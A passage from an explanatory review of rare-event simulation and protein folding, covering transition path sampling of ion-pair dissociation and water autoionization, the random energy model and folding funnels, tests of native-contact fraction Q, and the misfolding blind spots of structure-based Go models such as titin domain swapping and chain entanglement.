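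Singh, Das and Limmer (2025) point out in *Variational path sampling of rare dynamical events* that traditional path sampling also relies on reversibility to be efficient, and driven systems are not reversible.

### An ion pair in water

Salt dissolves when water separates its sodium and chloride ions, and the obvious reaction coordinate for a single pair is the distance between them. In 1999 Geissler, Dellago and Chandler sampled transition paths for a model pair in water. The ions separated along a wide range of pathways, and collective motions of the water played an important part. The transition states spanned a broad range of distances, so the distance alone was not enough to predict whether the ions would separate.

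Ion pairs in contact stayed together for about 20 picoseconds on average. Transition state theory, with the distance between the ions as the coordinate, predicted about 3. In an exponential rate formula, this factor of seven corresponds to a missing barrier of about 1.9 kT. Geissler and colleagues traced the delay to free-energy barriers in the arrangement of the water, which the distance does not measure, rather than to random kicks from the water knocking the ions back.

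Later studies disagreed about how much of the water matters. In *Toward the Mechanism of Ionic Dissociation in Water*, Ballard and Dellago estimated committors directly, confirmed that the distance between the ions is insufficient, and found that the outcome was sensitive to water far from the ions. *Transmission coefficients, committors, and solvent coordinates in ion-pair dissociation* (2014) argued that the innermost layer of water around the ions is enough to predict the committor. It also found that trajectories recross the surface where q = 1/2, and concluded that no coordinate based only on positions can fully prevent this.

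Wilke, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *NaCl Dissociation Explored Through Predictive Power Path Sampling Analysis*, returned to the problem with replica exchange transition interface sampling. This method places a series of boundaries, or interfaces, between A and B. Theirs were at ion distances of 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.1 and 7.0 Å, with A ending at the first and B starting at the last. For each interface before B, the program samples every kind of trajectory that leaves A and gets at least that far, including those that then fall back. The share of these paths that also cross the next interface is a probability P, and the rate is

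k = f × P₁ × P₂ × … × P₅

where f is how often the system leaves A. They found f = 1,728 and k = 6.5 per nanosecond, so about one departure in 266 reached B. That corresponds to a success rate of roughly one in three at each of the five stages.

The calculation took 180 million time steps, or 360 nanoseconds of simulated time, and produced 3,207 distinct dissociations. An ordinary simulation of that length would have produced at most about 2,300, so path sampling offered little advantage with such a low barrier. Wilke and colleagues chose the reaction to test how to find the variables that matter, and they note that path sampling's advantage grows exponentially as events become rarer.

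To find those variables, they recorded the arrangement of the water each time the ions first reached a given distance, and looked for the feature that best predicted whether the pair would separate completely. The candidates included 21 variables designed by earlier researchers and 4,636 distances between nearby atoms. They scored each candidate by the chance of complete separation it predicted, averaged over the pairs that did separate, so a perfect predictor would score 1.

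| Variables | Score at 3.2 Å | Score at 3.7 Å, the barrier top |
|---|---|---|
| Number of water molecules bridging the two ions | 0.086 | 0.427 |
| Distance from sodium to its sixth-closest oxygen | 0.079 | 0.427 |
| Best pair of variables | 0.103 | 0.442 |
| Best set of three | 0.108 | 0.446 |

People had to design the count of bridging waters, including choosing how close a molecule must be to count. The distance to the sixth oxygen came from an automatically generated list and did almost as well. It also pointed to a mechanism in which, as the chloride leaves, a sixth water molecule moves into the layer around the sodium, mostly from the opposite side, until six oxygens surround the ion. The water around the chloride was less informative. Scores at 3.2 Å were low, so even the best variables leave most of the outcome undecided at this early stage.

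### How water splits

Water molecules occasionally split into hydronium (H₃O⁺) and hydroxide (OH⁻) ions, which determines the pH of pure water. A given molecule splits only about once in ten hours. Simulating a breaking bond requires calculating forces from quantum mechanics, so even a few picoseconds took a lot of computation when Geissler, Dellago, Chandler, Jürg Hutter and Michele Parrinello applied transition path sampling to the reaction in 2001.

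In the simulated trajectories, the event began with a rare, strong fluctuation in the electric field from the surrounding molecules. The new ions then moved apart as protons hopped along a chain of hydrogen bonds, the weak links between water molecules. The ions could quickly recombine until the chain broke, which gave them time to drift farther away. Two pairs of ions the same distance apart can therefore have very different chances of recombining, depending on whether a chain still connects them. A researcher who drove the simulation by stretching the breaking bond would have had no reason to look at that chain.

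The study collected only about ten independent events and didn't establish what causes the electric field to fluctuate. In *Local initiation conditions for water autoionization*, Moqadam, Lervik and colleagues (2018) asked whether nearby water triggers a water molecule to split or whether the split depends on order across many distant molecules, and identified conditions in the nearby water. According to Wilke and colleagues, the 2018 analysis used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to pick variables from a large set, and then tested combinations of up to four.

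Dasgupta, Cassone and Paesani (2025), in *Nuclear Quantum Effects and the Grotthuss Mechanism*, studied the same reaction with a neural network trained on accurate quantum-mechanical energies, which made much broader sampling practical. They used enhanced sampling instead of path sampling and concluded that proton hopping (the Grotthuss mechanism) and the quantum behaviour of the nuclei determine the pH. Most path sampling treats nuclei as classical particles, so it would miss these quantum effects however many paths it collected.

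### A crystal that changes form

Terephthalic acid, an ingredient of polyester, can pack into more than one crystal structure. In *Surface-Mediated Nucleation in the Solid-State Polymorph Transformation of Terephthalic Acid* (2007), Beckham, Peters and colleagues studied how one structure turns into another. They generated the paths with aimless shooting, then ranked candidate coordinates by likelihood maximization. From simulations of two crystal sizes, they concluded that the surface plays a central part in starting the transformation.

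Beckham, Peters and Trout (2008), in *Evidence for a size dependent nucleation mechanism in solid state polymorph transformations*, repeated the analysis on larger crystals, using more than 500 candidate variables, and found that the mechanism changes with size. The smaller crystals distort as a whole, whereas in the larger ones the new structure starts at a corner. Path sampling can therefore be unbiased for the simulated system and still give the wrong mechanism for a real crystal, which is far larger than any of these.

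### When the sampler stays on one route

Because the sampler builds each path from an old one, it can be slow to switch routes. Suppose one accepted move in a thousand switches routes. After 500 accepted moves, there is a 61% chance that the sampler has never switched, in which case the collected paths would all show the same mechanism. Running several samplers at once helps only if they start on different routes. Minh and Sarupria make the same point about machine-guided path sampling, the neural-network version of the method.

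A high barrier between reaction routes doesn't always trap the sampler in one of them. In *Chemical dynamics of the protonated water trimer analyzed by transition path sampling*, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler studied three water molecules sharing an extra proton. They found two main classes of pathway, and the sampler visited both in the correct proportion despite a high potential-energy barrier between their transition states. A new trajectory started from lower down the slope can cross either transition state, so the sampler can switch routes without crossing the barrier between them directly.

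Replica exchange transition interface sampling makes such switches more likely. If a path in the set for the 3.4 Å interface also crosses 3.6 Å, it qualifies for the next set, and the program can swap it with a path from there. Paths that only have to go a short way from A can change direction easily, and swaps carry these changes up to the sets that reach the barrier. The program accepts a swap whenever both paths meet the requirements of their new sets, so the number of interfaces depends on the height of the barrier and not on the number of atoms. Exchange between temperatures, by contrast, needs more copies as the system grows. The interfaces require a coordinate that measures progress from A to B, but Wilke and colleagues say it can be very simple.

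Long-lived intermediates also make path sampling slow. If a molecule crosses two barriers in a nanosecond each but waits ten microseconds in the valley between them, nearly all the computing time for each path is spent simulating the wait. As with shooting tests, the remedy is to treat the valley as its own state and sample the two crossings separately. Crossings can also be slow without a deep valley, because the system drifts back and forth on a broad barrier. Minh and Sarupria give salt nucleation as an example. For long paths, *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (2022) recommends one-way shooting, which replaces only the part of the path on one side of the shooting point. *Precision shooting* uses disturbances so small that the new path stays close to the old one for longer, which keeps the success rate up even for very long paths.

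### Products that nobody named

Transition path sampling can find an unexpected route to a known product, but it can't be relied on to find an unexpected product. Suppose a molecule in state A can turn into B over a barrier of 15 kT, or into an unknown product C over a barrier of 10 kT. With equal prefactors, the reaction to C is about 150 times faster. A sampler that collects paths from A to B can still run indefinitely without revealing C, because it keeps only paths that end in B. Some of its failed trajectories might enter C and stay there until they hit a time limit, and a researcher who examined them could notice. But the sampler stops any trajectory that returns to A, so it never simulates the long wait in A during which most escapes to C begin.

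Finding products that nobody had guessed requires a search that doesn't start from a list of them. *Complex Reaction Network Thermodynamic and Kinetic Autoconstruction*, published in 2021, describes such a search for oxygen reacting with clusters of four silver atoms. The method runs quantum-mechanical simulations with replica exchange between temperatures and builds a network from the reactions that occur. The hot simulations react often enough to produce species that nobody specified in advance, but they also distort the proportions of the products. For example, reactions with energy barriers of 20 and 25 kT at 300 K have rates that differ by a factor of about 150 at that temperature, but only about 5 at 900 K. A high-temperature search is therefore good for finding the slower product but not for estimating how often it forms at room temperature.

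*Revealing the Atomistic Mechanism of Rare Events in Molecular Dynamics* (Kresse, Sikorski and Weber, 2025) describes another method that does not require naming the end states. It trains a neural network to approximate the slowest mode of the simulated motion, traces a path along which this mode changes, and starts new simulations from points on the path to improve the next round of training. The method worked on alanine dipeptide without a prior choice of states or coordinates. However, it can only learn from configurations that the simulations have reached, and the restarts concentrate on the slowest process already found, so a product behind a barrier that no run has crossed would stay unknown.

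Other searches start from two known end states and look for routes between them. In *All Paths All at Once*, Chang (2026) moves copies of the system from both ends by random steps, using only their energies, and then assembles chains of configurations that connect the two ends. On simple two-dimensional test surfaces, the search found an intermediate and two competing routes without any guess at the transition state. For eight of nine small gas-phase reactions, the highest energy on the chain was within 0.76 kJ/mol of the true barrier. For alanine dipeptide, the search found four chains between C7eq and C7ax after more than three million energy calculations, but their highest energies were 12 to 25 kJ/mol too high, or about 5 to 10 kT at room temperature. Chang ran only one search per system, so the results don't show how often such a search would miss a route.

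## Why can protein folding be described with one or two numbers?

A protein chain can take far more shapes than a pair of ions in water, yet the fraction of native contacts, Q, describes the folding of many small proteins surprisingly well. The explanation begins with an argument that proteins should never fold.

### Levinthal's count

Cyrus Levinthal argued in 1969 that a protein can't fold by trying every possible structure. If each residue of a 100-residue protein has three possible conformations, which is more likely than two according to Encyclopedia.pub, the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, structures. It can't switch between them faster than about once per picosecond, the time of a thermal vibration, so trying them all would take more than 10^28 years. Proteins generally fold in milliseconds to seconds (Karplus, 1997).

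Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues point out in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* that the same argument would rule out crystallization, which does happen. The flaw is the assumption that the chain is equally likely to visit every structure on the way. That would be true if the energy landscape, meaning the energy of every possible structure, were flat with a single hole, like a golf course.

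*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) showed with a simple model that even a modest slope, a bias of a few kT against locally unfavourable configurations, cuts the search to a biologically reasonable time. A rough calculation illustrates this. With no bias, each residue is in the right conformation a third of the time. If each of the two wrong conformations is 2 kT higher in energy, the residue is right with probability 1/(1 + 2e^-2), or 0.79, and all 100 residues are right at once in about one try in 2.5 × 10^10. At one try per picosecond, that takes 25 milliseconds.

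This calculation assumes that every residue can settle into its correct conformation independently of the others. In a real chain, much of the energy comes from contacts between residues that are far apart in the sequence, and a move that makes one good contact often forces several bad ones.

### Frustration

Physicists call such conflicts frustration and had studied them in spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which some pairs of atomic magnets have their lowest energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite directions. The two kinds of pair are mixed at random, so no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) applied the theory of spin glasses to proteins in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*. They noticed that folded proteins have remarkably little frustration, since the local structure of the chain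 and its overall packing seldom conflict, and called this the principle of minimal frustration.

Bryngelson and colleagues use the example of a chain of 27 beads of two types on a cubic grid. Two beads that touch without being neighbours along the chain lower the energy by 3 units if they are the same type and by 1 if they are not. The most compact shapes are cubes with 28 contacts. One sequence can fold into a cube in which all 28 contacts join beads of the same type, giving an energy of −84. Another sequence has four mismatched contacts even in its lowest-energy cube, giving an energy of −76.

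The larger difference is in the structures just above the best one in energy. The first sequence has a structure with an energy of −78 that shares 26 of the 28 correct contacts, while the second has one at −72 that shares only 9. A chain stuck in that second structure has to mostly unfold before it can reach the best one. In the simulations, the first sequence folded well and the second did not.

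### How far below the rest must the native structure lie?

Bryngelson and Wolynes answered this with the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida had developed for spin glasses. They treated the energies of misfolded structures as independent random draws from a bell curve instead of calculating each one. A bell curve is reasonable because each energy is the sum of many contact energies.

Measure temperature in energy units, so that k = 1. Let the chain have e^S misfolded structures with an average energy of zero and a standard deviation of ΔE. The number of structures with energy near E is then roughly

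n(E) = exp(S − E²/2ΔE²)

Each has a Boltzmann weight of exp(−E/T). The product of the number and the weight peaks at E = −ΔE²/T, so nearly all misfolded chains have energies close to that value. Putting it into n(E) gives the number of structures among which they are spread:

exp(S − ΔE²/2T²)

This number shrinks as the chain cools, and it falls to one at the glass temperature

Tg = ΔE/√(2S)

Below Tg the chain is frozen into one of its few lowest-energy misfolded structures, with an energy of about −ΔE√(2S). Different copies of the same protein freeze into different structures.

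Now add the native structure at energy −G, where G is called the stability gap. It is a single structure, so it has no entropy, and its free energy is also −G. The free energy of the misfolded structures is their typical energy minus T times their entropy, which works out to −TS − ΔE²/2T. The two are equal at the folding temperature Tf:

G = Tf·S + ΔE²/(2Tf)

The right-hand side is smallest at T = Tg, where it equals ΔE√(2S). If G is below that value, the equation has no solution, and a cooling chain freezes into a misfolded structure instead of folding. The chain folds reliably only if

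G > ΔE√(2S)

which means that the native energy has to lie below the lowest energy that the misfolded structures reach by chance.

If S = 100, ΔE = 10 and G = 200, the threshold is 141 and Tg is 0.71. The equation is then 200 = 100T + 50/T, which gives Tf = 1.71. (The other solution, 0.29, is below Tg, where the formula no longer applies.) As it cools, this chain folds well above the temperature at which it could freeze. With G = 150 the folding temperature drops to 1.0, and with G = 130, which is below the threshold, the chain has no folding temperature.

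An S of 100 means about 3 × 10^43 structures, somewhat fewer than Levinthal's count. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, estimate that a compact chain has only about 1.5 backbone conformations per residue, which gives an S of about 41 for 100 residues. They also note that G, S and the square of ΔE all grow in proportion to the chain's length, so Tf/Tg does not depend on length. They cite measurements on legumin, a seed protein, as evidence that this ratio is above 1 in real proteins. The folded protein unfolded at about 410 K and the unfolded material turned glassy at about 320 K, a ratio of 1.3. The sample was dense, and they think the ratio is probably too low for single proteins in water.

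Frustration slows the chain even above Tg. Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that the time to escape from a typical misfolded structure is proportional to exp(ΔE²/T²), so with ΔE = 3T each escape takes about 8,000 times longer than on a smooth landscape. As the temperature falls to Tg, the escape time rises to the time needed to search all e^S structures, as in Levinthal's problem.

### The funnel

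So far the model has treated the native structure as one deep energy minimum among random ones. It becomes realistic when structures that partly resemble the native one also have lower energies. Bryngelson and colleagues assume that a correct contact sometimes raises the energy but lowers it on average. The landscape then slopes towards the native structure from every side, with many high-energy structures at the top and few low-energy ones at the bottom. This is the folding funnel, and Q measures how far down the funnel the chain has moved.

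The random energy model can now be applied separately to the structures at each value of Q:

F(Q) = E(Q) − ΔE(Q)²/2T − T·S(Q)

Here E(Q) is the average energy of those structures, ΔE(Q) their spread in energy and S(Q) the logarithm of their number. As Q rises, the average energy and the entropy both fall, but not necessarily at the same rate. Suppose that folding lowers the energy by 100 kT and that the loss of entropy raises the free energy by 100 kT, so the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. If the chain has lost half of that entropy at the halfway point but its energy has fallen by only 45 kT, it faces a barrier of 5 kT (assuming that ΔE is the same throughout). Onuchic and colleagues call the exact origin of the barrier subtle. They mention the entropy that the chain loses when it forms a contact, and possibly forces that involve more than two residues at a time.

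A profile along Q predicts how a chain folds only if chains with the same Q are likely to fold in similar ways. Above the glass temperature, a chain can move among a representative sample of the structures at a given Q, so how it folds depends much more on Q than on where it started. Below the glass temperature, each chain can reach only a few structures, and one number can't describe its folding because that depends on which trap it is in.

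The glass temperature also changes during folding, because it depends on S(Q), which shrinks as Q rises. A chain can therefore start out mobile and become glassy near the end. Onuchic and colleagues conclude that small proteins take many routes early on and settle into distinct pathways only once much of the structure is correct. Those pathways depend on the details of the sequence. On this account, Q should describe folding best in the early stages and at the main barrier, and worst among nearly folded structures.

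### Why most sequences would not fold this way

Being a chain molecule is not enough to produce a funnel. The random energy model gives a rough idea of how rare funnels are. For a chain with S = 100 and ΔE = 10, the chance that some structure has an energy below −150 is about one in ten million. For −200 it is about one in 10^45. These figures are only illustrative, because they depend heavily on treating the energies as independent. But there are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so a fraction of one in 10^45 would still leave about 10^85 for evolution to select from.

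Laboratory evidence also supports this. Bryngelson and colleagues cite experiments in which random and designed sequences usually had several folded structures. They attribute the smoothness of natural landscapes to evolution, which favours sequences that fold quickly to a stable structure. Selection only has to make a protein good enough, so some frustration should remain. Q therefore works because of evolutionary selection, and there is no reason to expect one number to work for a complex system that has not undergone similar selection.

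### Testing Q on simulations that were not built around it

Many early successes of Q came from structure-based models, in which only native contacts attract, so Q was almost certain to do well. A fairer test became possible when D. E. Shaw's group built specialised computers and simulated every atom of small proteins and the surrounding water as the proteins folded and unfolded many times. Their force field did not depend on the native structure, and they applied no bias.

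*Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations* (Best, Hummer and Eaton, 2013) analysed nine of these proteins, with 20 to 80 residues and folding times from microseconds to milliseconds. It used the transition-path test described earlier, in which the probability of being on a transition path peaks at 0.5 for a perfect coordinate.

For a variant of protein G, the peak was about 0.45, at Q = 0.67. A structure-based model of protein G gave 0.46, at Q = 0.5. The positions differ at least partly because the two models define contacts differently. The curves for the other proteins also had sharp peaks with heights near 0.5. A few exceeded 0.5, but with large uncertainties because there were so few crossings. If the average committor at the peak is 1/2, a peak of 0.45 implies that the committors there have a standard deviation of about 0.16. This is slightly above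 the 0.15 limit that Baron Peters suggested as a minimum standard, so Q is a good but imperfect coordinate for this protein.

Best and colleagues also examined each pair of residues, because Q could score well even if non-native contacts mattered. They first compared how long each contact lasted during crossings with how long it lasted in the unfolded state. Native contacts tended to last longer during crossings, but non-native ones did not, apart from a small group. Nearly all of that group were next to native contacts in the sequence. The same thing happened in the structure-based model, where non-native contacts don't attract at all, so geometry alone is enough to explain it. The researchers then tested how well each contact predicted that the protein was in the middle of a crossing, and the result was similar. Some native contacts predicted little, such as those in one hairpin of the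 protein G variant, which was mostly formed before folding began.

The exception was α3D, a bundle of three helices designed from scratch. During crossings, its helices often packed against one another in shifted positions, held by contacts absent from the folded protein. Each helix has a repeating sequence, which probably makes a shifted fit almost as good as the correct one. Best and colleagues suggest that the designers had optimised the stability of the correct structure without making the wrong ones unfavourable. λ-repressor, a natural protein, showed a similar pattern, so the problem may be more common among helical proteins.

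### How much the test covers

The choice of proteins favoured Q to some degree. Best and colleagues included only proteins that showed a barrier along Q, which would have excluded any whose barrier Q hid completely. All nine were also small, and many fold unusually fast, so Best and colleagues considered whether they might have had too little opportunity to form wrong contacts. They found that the unfolded chains were nearly as compact as the folded ones, with a radius at most about 10% larger in almost every case, which should have allowed plenty of wrong contacts. However, they leave open whether real unfolded proteins are that compact. They also note that Q is often a poor coordinate in grid models of folding. They suspect this is because chains on a grid can make only a limited set of moves, so a chain with a high Q may still be many moves from the folded state.

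The transition-path test checks a coordinate only at the main barrier, so Q could score well on it despite having merged four compact basins in the earlier λ-repressor simulations. The good score is also compatible with Sergei Krivov's results, in which optimised coordinates separated basins that a cruder coordinate had merged.

Thukral, Daidone and Smith (2011), in *Structured Pathway across the Transition State for Peptide Folding*, simulated a smaller system, a 15-residue hairpin, for a total of 15 microseconds and picked out transition states using Q and a measure of backbone shape. Of these, 52.7% went on to the folded state and 47.3% to the unfolded state. The split is close to the ideal 50/50, but it is an average over all the configurations, some of which were probably already committed to one state. When the peptide left the folded state, entered the transition region and then returned,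 about 65% of the structures in that region already had the middle of the hairpin in place, while most of the other structures there did not. Transition states chosen with another pair of coordinates overlapped with the first set by only about 70%, which the researchers considered acceptable. Most of their transition states also had a non-native contact between a tryptophan side chain and the turn.

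The funnel theory expects proteins to fold by multiple pathways. These matter if chains with the same Q have different chances of folding depending on their route. In *On the Origins of the Weak Folding Cooperativity*, a study of the small designed protein FSD-1, two of 20 simulations reached the folded state, through different transition states. Two successes are too few to show whether Q would have distinguished those transition states. A clearer problem arises when part of the chain has to thread through a loop formed by the rest. In *Folding kinetics of an entangled protein* (2023), some simulated chains folded quickly, while others fell into a trap and could finish only by a slow threading step. A trapped chain can have many correct contacts and still take a long time to fold, because one part of a chain can't pass through another.

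Q can also miss the first stage of a process. *Atomistic mechanism of transmembrane helix association* (2020) applied the contact test to helices that cross two barriers as they pair up inside a membrane. Native contacts formed only at the second barrier, while many different contacts predicted that the helices would get past the first.

Even two variables don't always show which way a folding chain moves. In *Protein Folding as a Complex Reaction*, Chekmarev (2015) reports that in simulations of several model proteins, the average flow of folding chains did not generally follow the slope of a two-variable free-energy surface. In places the flow circulated, as chains partly folded and unfolded again, and the surface showed no clear sign of this.

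Protein size may be the most serious limit on this kind of description. Voelz, Jäger and colleagues (2012) studied acyl-CoA binding protein, which has 86 residues and takes about 10 milliseconds to fold, and found that structure also forms slowly within its unfolded state. Larger proteins often consist of several domains, regions that can fold more or less separately. If a protein has two equal domains, Q = 0.5 could mean that the first has folded, that the second has, or that both are half folded. A single Q for the whole chain can't distinguish these cases, but a separate Q for each domain can.

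## What do models built around the folded structure fail to see?

The fraction of native contacts, Q, does not count contacts that the folded protein lacks. Some simulation models also leave these contacts out of the energy. In 1975 Taketomi, Ueda and Nobuhiro Gō simulated chains on a grid in which only the pairs of residues that touch in the folded structure attracted one another. Researchers now call models of this kind structure-based models or Gō models. They fold quickly, often by the same steps as the real protein, but they cannot misfold in many of the ways a real protein can.

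### The energy function

Clementi, Nymeyer and Onuchic (2000), in *Topological and energetic factors*, used a version that other groups adopted widely. Each residue is a single bead. Springs keep neighbouring beads at their native distances and angles, and another term favours the native twists of the chain. The rest of the energy is a sum over pairs of beads at least four places apart along the chain. For two beads at a distance r, it is

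V(r) = ε[5(σ/r)¹² − 6(σ/r)¹⁰] if the residues touch in the folded structure, and ε′(4 Å/r)¹² if they do not

where σ is the pair's distance in the folded structure, ε the strength of the attraction and ε′ the strength of the repulsion. At r = σ the bracket equals 5 − 6 = −1, so a native pair has its lowest energy, −ε, at exactly its native distance. At 1.5 times that distance only 7% of the attraction is left. A non-native pair has a positive energy at every distance.

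So no arrangement of the chain can have a lower energy than the folded one. Every native contact also has the same strength, whichever amino acids form it, so the sequence affects the model only through the folded structure.

### What the folded structure is enough to predict

Researchers usually test these models against Φ-values. Experimenters obtain a Φ-value by mutating one residue, measuring how much the folding barrier rises, and dividing that increase by the stability the protein loses. If a mutation lowers stability by 2 kcal/mol and slows folding tenfold at room temperature, the barrier has risen by 1.4 kcal/mol. Φ is then 0.7, which means that most of the affected structure is already in place at the transition state. If Φ is near 0, that part of the protein is probably still unfolded there.

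Clementi and colleagues calculated Φ-values by removing one native contact at a time. In their model of CI2, a 64-residue enzyme inhibitor, the contacts of the outer strands with the helix had Φ-values nearly all below 0.2, and in experiments those strands are also unstructured at the transition state. In their model of the src SH3 domain, another small protein, the two turns that form early in the real protein also formed early. Three larger proteins, barnase, RNase H and CheY, fold through intermediates, and so did their models, with mostly the right parts in place. The clearest failure was barnase's first helix, which packs against the rest of the protein early in experiments but late in the model.

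Experiments on real proteins also suggest that shape matters more than sequence. Two SH3 domains that share only about 30% of their residues have strongly correlated Φ-values.

*Insights from Coarse-Grained Gō Models for Protein Folding and Dynamics* (Hills and Brooks, 2009) reports that Gō models agree qualitatively with experiments on Φ-values, mechanisms and folding rates for a growing number of proteins. One study compared CheY with two relatives, using contact strengths that depended on the amino acids. In one relative, Spo0F, contacts in the second half of the chain formed first and temporarily blocked the first half. Spo0F is also the slowest of the three to fold in experiments.

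The models need little computing because they have one bead per residue and no water. Tian and Best (2016), in *Structural Determinants of Misfolding in Multidomain Proteins*, ran 1,024 simulations of 12 microseconds for each of seven proteins, or about 12 milliseconds per protein. However, everything happens faster in these models than in real proteins, so simulated times don't match real ones. Clementi and colleagues also did not expect their barrier heights to be accurate.

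The results also depend on details of the model. Elcock (2006), in *Molecular Simulations of Cotranslational Protein Folding*, adjusted ε until the whole protein had roughly its measured stability, then predicted the behaviour of shortened chains. Only nearly complete chains were stable, as in experiments. But the free-energy profile for barnase did not show, at any temperature, the intermediate that Clementi and colleagues had found. Hills and Brooks add that one of CheY's relatives had a lower folding barrier because its structure came from a different experimental method, which gave it fewer native contacts.

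### How a trap disappears

A structure-based model can remove the low-energy structures that compete with the folded one. In the grid simulations of Bryngelson and colleagues, a chain of 27 beads folded badly. Its best structure had 28 contacts and an energy of −76, and a trap at −72 shared only 9 of those contacts. If a structure-based model of the same chain gives each of the 28 native contacts an equal share of the −76, or about −2.7, the trap's energy rises to about −24 because only its 9 native contacts count. The gap between the two structures grows from 4 units to about 52, so the model chain should fold well even though the original did not.

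More sampling cannot recover the trap in a structure-based model, because the model's energy function does not stabilize the trap. When a free-energy surface hides a barrier, by contrast, the trajectory behind the surface still contains the missing information. According to *Human Frataxin Folds Via an Intermediate State* (2016), the only non-native shapes a structure-based model can form are those that result from the balance between native contacts and entropy.

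How much this matters depends on the protein. Schafer and colleagues argue that non-native contacts mainly add friction, which slows folding without changing its course, though they name Im7 as an exception. Best and colleagues analysed all-atom simulations from D. E. Shaw's group, and the results mostly support this view. But those simulations also included α3D, the designed protein whose helices packed in shifted positions, and a structure-based model would have nothing to hold the helices there.

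Single-molecule experiments on the enzyme SOD1 suggest that misfolding can begin late in the folding process. *Partially native intermediates mediate misfolding of SOD1 in single-molecule folding trajectories* (2017) found several misfolded states that branch off the normal pathway after a stable, native-like core has formed. A structure-based model might reproduce the core correctly but miss these misfolded states.

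### Titin domains that swap strands

Titin, a giant muscle protein, is a chain of many domains, and some neighbouring domains have similar structures. Borgia, Borgia and colleagues (2011), in *Single-molecule fluorescence reveals sequence-specific misfolding in multidomain proteins*, joined two copies of one domain, I27. They attached a dye near the start of the first copy and another near the end of the second, unfolded the pair with a chemical and let it refold. Energy passes between the dyes more efficiently when they are close together. The efficiency was 0.37 in correctly folded pairs and 0.93 in a single I27 with dyes at the same two positions.

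After refolding, 5.5% of the pairs also had an efficiency of 0.93. In these pairs, the first strand of one copy lay beside the last strand of the other, as if both belonged to one domain. The misfolded pairs lasted for days, although a single I27 domain unfolds in about half an hour.

The researchers explained this with a structure-based model that, unlike the standard kind, could misfold because they had changed one rule. In their version, if two residues attract each other within a domain, each also attracts the other's counterpart in the neighbouring domain. For example, if residues 20 and 60 touch in the folded domain, residue 20 of the first copy is also attracted to residue 60 of the second.

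Most simulated pairs folded correctly, but a few underwent domain swapping, forming two complete domains that were each built from strands of both copies. Nearly all the contacts in a swapped pair are native, so its energy is low. The pair can correct itself only if both swapped domains are unfolded at the same time, which is rare because each refolds much faster than it unfolds.

The model's explanation passed a further test. If strands can swap, a chain of three I27 copies with dyes on the first and third should misfold in two ways, between neighbours or between the two ends. The experiment found both, in about 9% and 3% of molecules, and simulations gave similar proportions.

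Tian and Best applied the same rule to seven kinds of domain. The model agreed with the available experiments on which ones misfold, including that protein G almost never does. Swapping depended more on how stable the first swapped domain was than on how fast it formed.

The model does not determine which strands swap. It produced five possible arrangements for I27, and the dye measurements could not distinguish them. Lafita, Tian and colleagues (2019) noted in *Tandem domain swapping* that no experimental structure of such a swapped pair existed.

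Misfolding also depends on how similar the sequences of neighbouring domains are. Borgia, Borgia and colleagues saw no stable misfolding when they joined I27 to its natural neighbour I28, which shares only 24% of its residues. I27 and I32, which are 42% identical, misfolded as often as two copies of I27. A model that applied the cross-domain rule at full strength would treat these two pairs the same. Lafita and colleagues describe the same limitation in their prediction tool, which assumes identical domains although most neighbouring domains of the same family differ.

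### A misfold outside the rule

Borgia, Kemplen and colleagues (2015), in *Transient misfolding dominates multidomain protein folding*, followed the refolding from a few milliseconds onwards. More than half of the molecules misfolded temporarily, even when I27 was joined to I28. Some had an efficiency of about 0.65, which no combination of native-like structures could explain. A kinetic model with six species fitted the data for two I27 copies with an error score of about 22, which rose to about 131 when the species at 0.65 was left out.

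The best candidate resembles amyloid, the fibres that many proteins form when identical segments from different molecules line up side by side. A strand of the first copy would pair with the same strand of the second, so each residue would sit next to its counterpart 93 places further along the chain. Peter Wolynes and colleagues had already predicted such a state using an energy function that depends partly on the sequence.

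The structure-based model could not produce this state, even with the cross-domain rule. The rule makes residues in different domains attract each other only if the same pair touches within one domain. No residue touches itself, so no residue attracts its counterpart in another domain.

To fix this, the team added attractions between twins, using a statistical score of how well amino acids pair in β-sheets. They shifted all these energies by −2.75 kT, the value that gave a temporary population most consistent with the experiment. In the new simulations, amyloid-like structures appeared early and later turned into correctly folded or swapped pairs. The simulations show that an amyloid-like state is compatible with the measurements, but they don't predict how much of it forms.

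The same problem arises when separate proteins aggregate. Hills and Brooks mention models that allow native contacts between molecules. Such models can produce aggregates in which proteins swap parts, but they cannot produce fibres in which each residue lies beside the same residue in the next protein unless the researcher adds an attraction between matching residues.

### Chains threaded the wrong way

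Some misfolded states appear in these models without any extra rule. In the CheY model of Clementi and colleagues, the chain sometimes formed all five helices too early, at Q of about 0.4, and had to unfold partly before it could finish folding. Every contact in this trap was native, but the contacts had formed in the wrong order. Experiments on CheY had also pointed to an early intermediate with all the helices formed.

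Entangled states are a longer-lived example. A contact between two distant parts of a chain closes a loop, and one end of the chain may pass through that loop. *Protein entanglement misfolding determines divergent fates* (2026) distinguishes two errors, threading a loop that should be empty and failing to thread one that should be filled. Most native contacts can form in either case, so the energy is low, and the chain has to break many of them to correct the error.

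Edward O'Brien's group at Pennsylvania State University has studied these entangled misfolded states since 2021. According to *It is theoretically possible to avoid misfolding into non-covalent lasso entanglements* (2024), about half of 122 *E. coli* proteins had some entangled misfolded molecules in the group's structure-based simulations. *Native entanglement misfolding contributes to age-associated structural changes* (2026) compared 24 yeast proteins whose folded structures contain a threaded loop with 24 of similar length that have none. The proteins with a threaded loop had a median misfolded share of 27.9% near the end of the simulations and were about seven times more likely to misfold.

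A chain of large beads might tangle in ways that a real chain cannot, and *Is Posttranslational Folding More Efficient Than Refolding from a Denatured State* (2023) lists this as a possible limitation, so the group has looked for the tangles in more detailed models. Extrapolating from all-atom simulations of two of the bacterial proteins, CAT-III and DDLB, suggested that the tangles would last at least two hours. Measurements of enzyme activity and of where other enzymes cut the proteins agreed with the coarse model's predictions. Small proteins also became briefly entangled in the all-atom folding simulations by D. E. Shaw's group. Vu, Sitarik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native entanglement protein misfolding observed in all-atom simulations*, report further all-atom evidence, supported by experimental structures. So the tangles are not only an artifact of the beads, although the coarse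 model may over- or underestimate how common they are.

### What the repairs require

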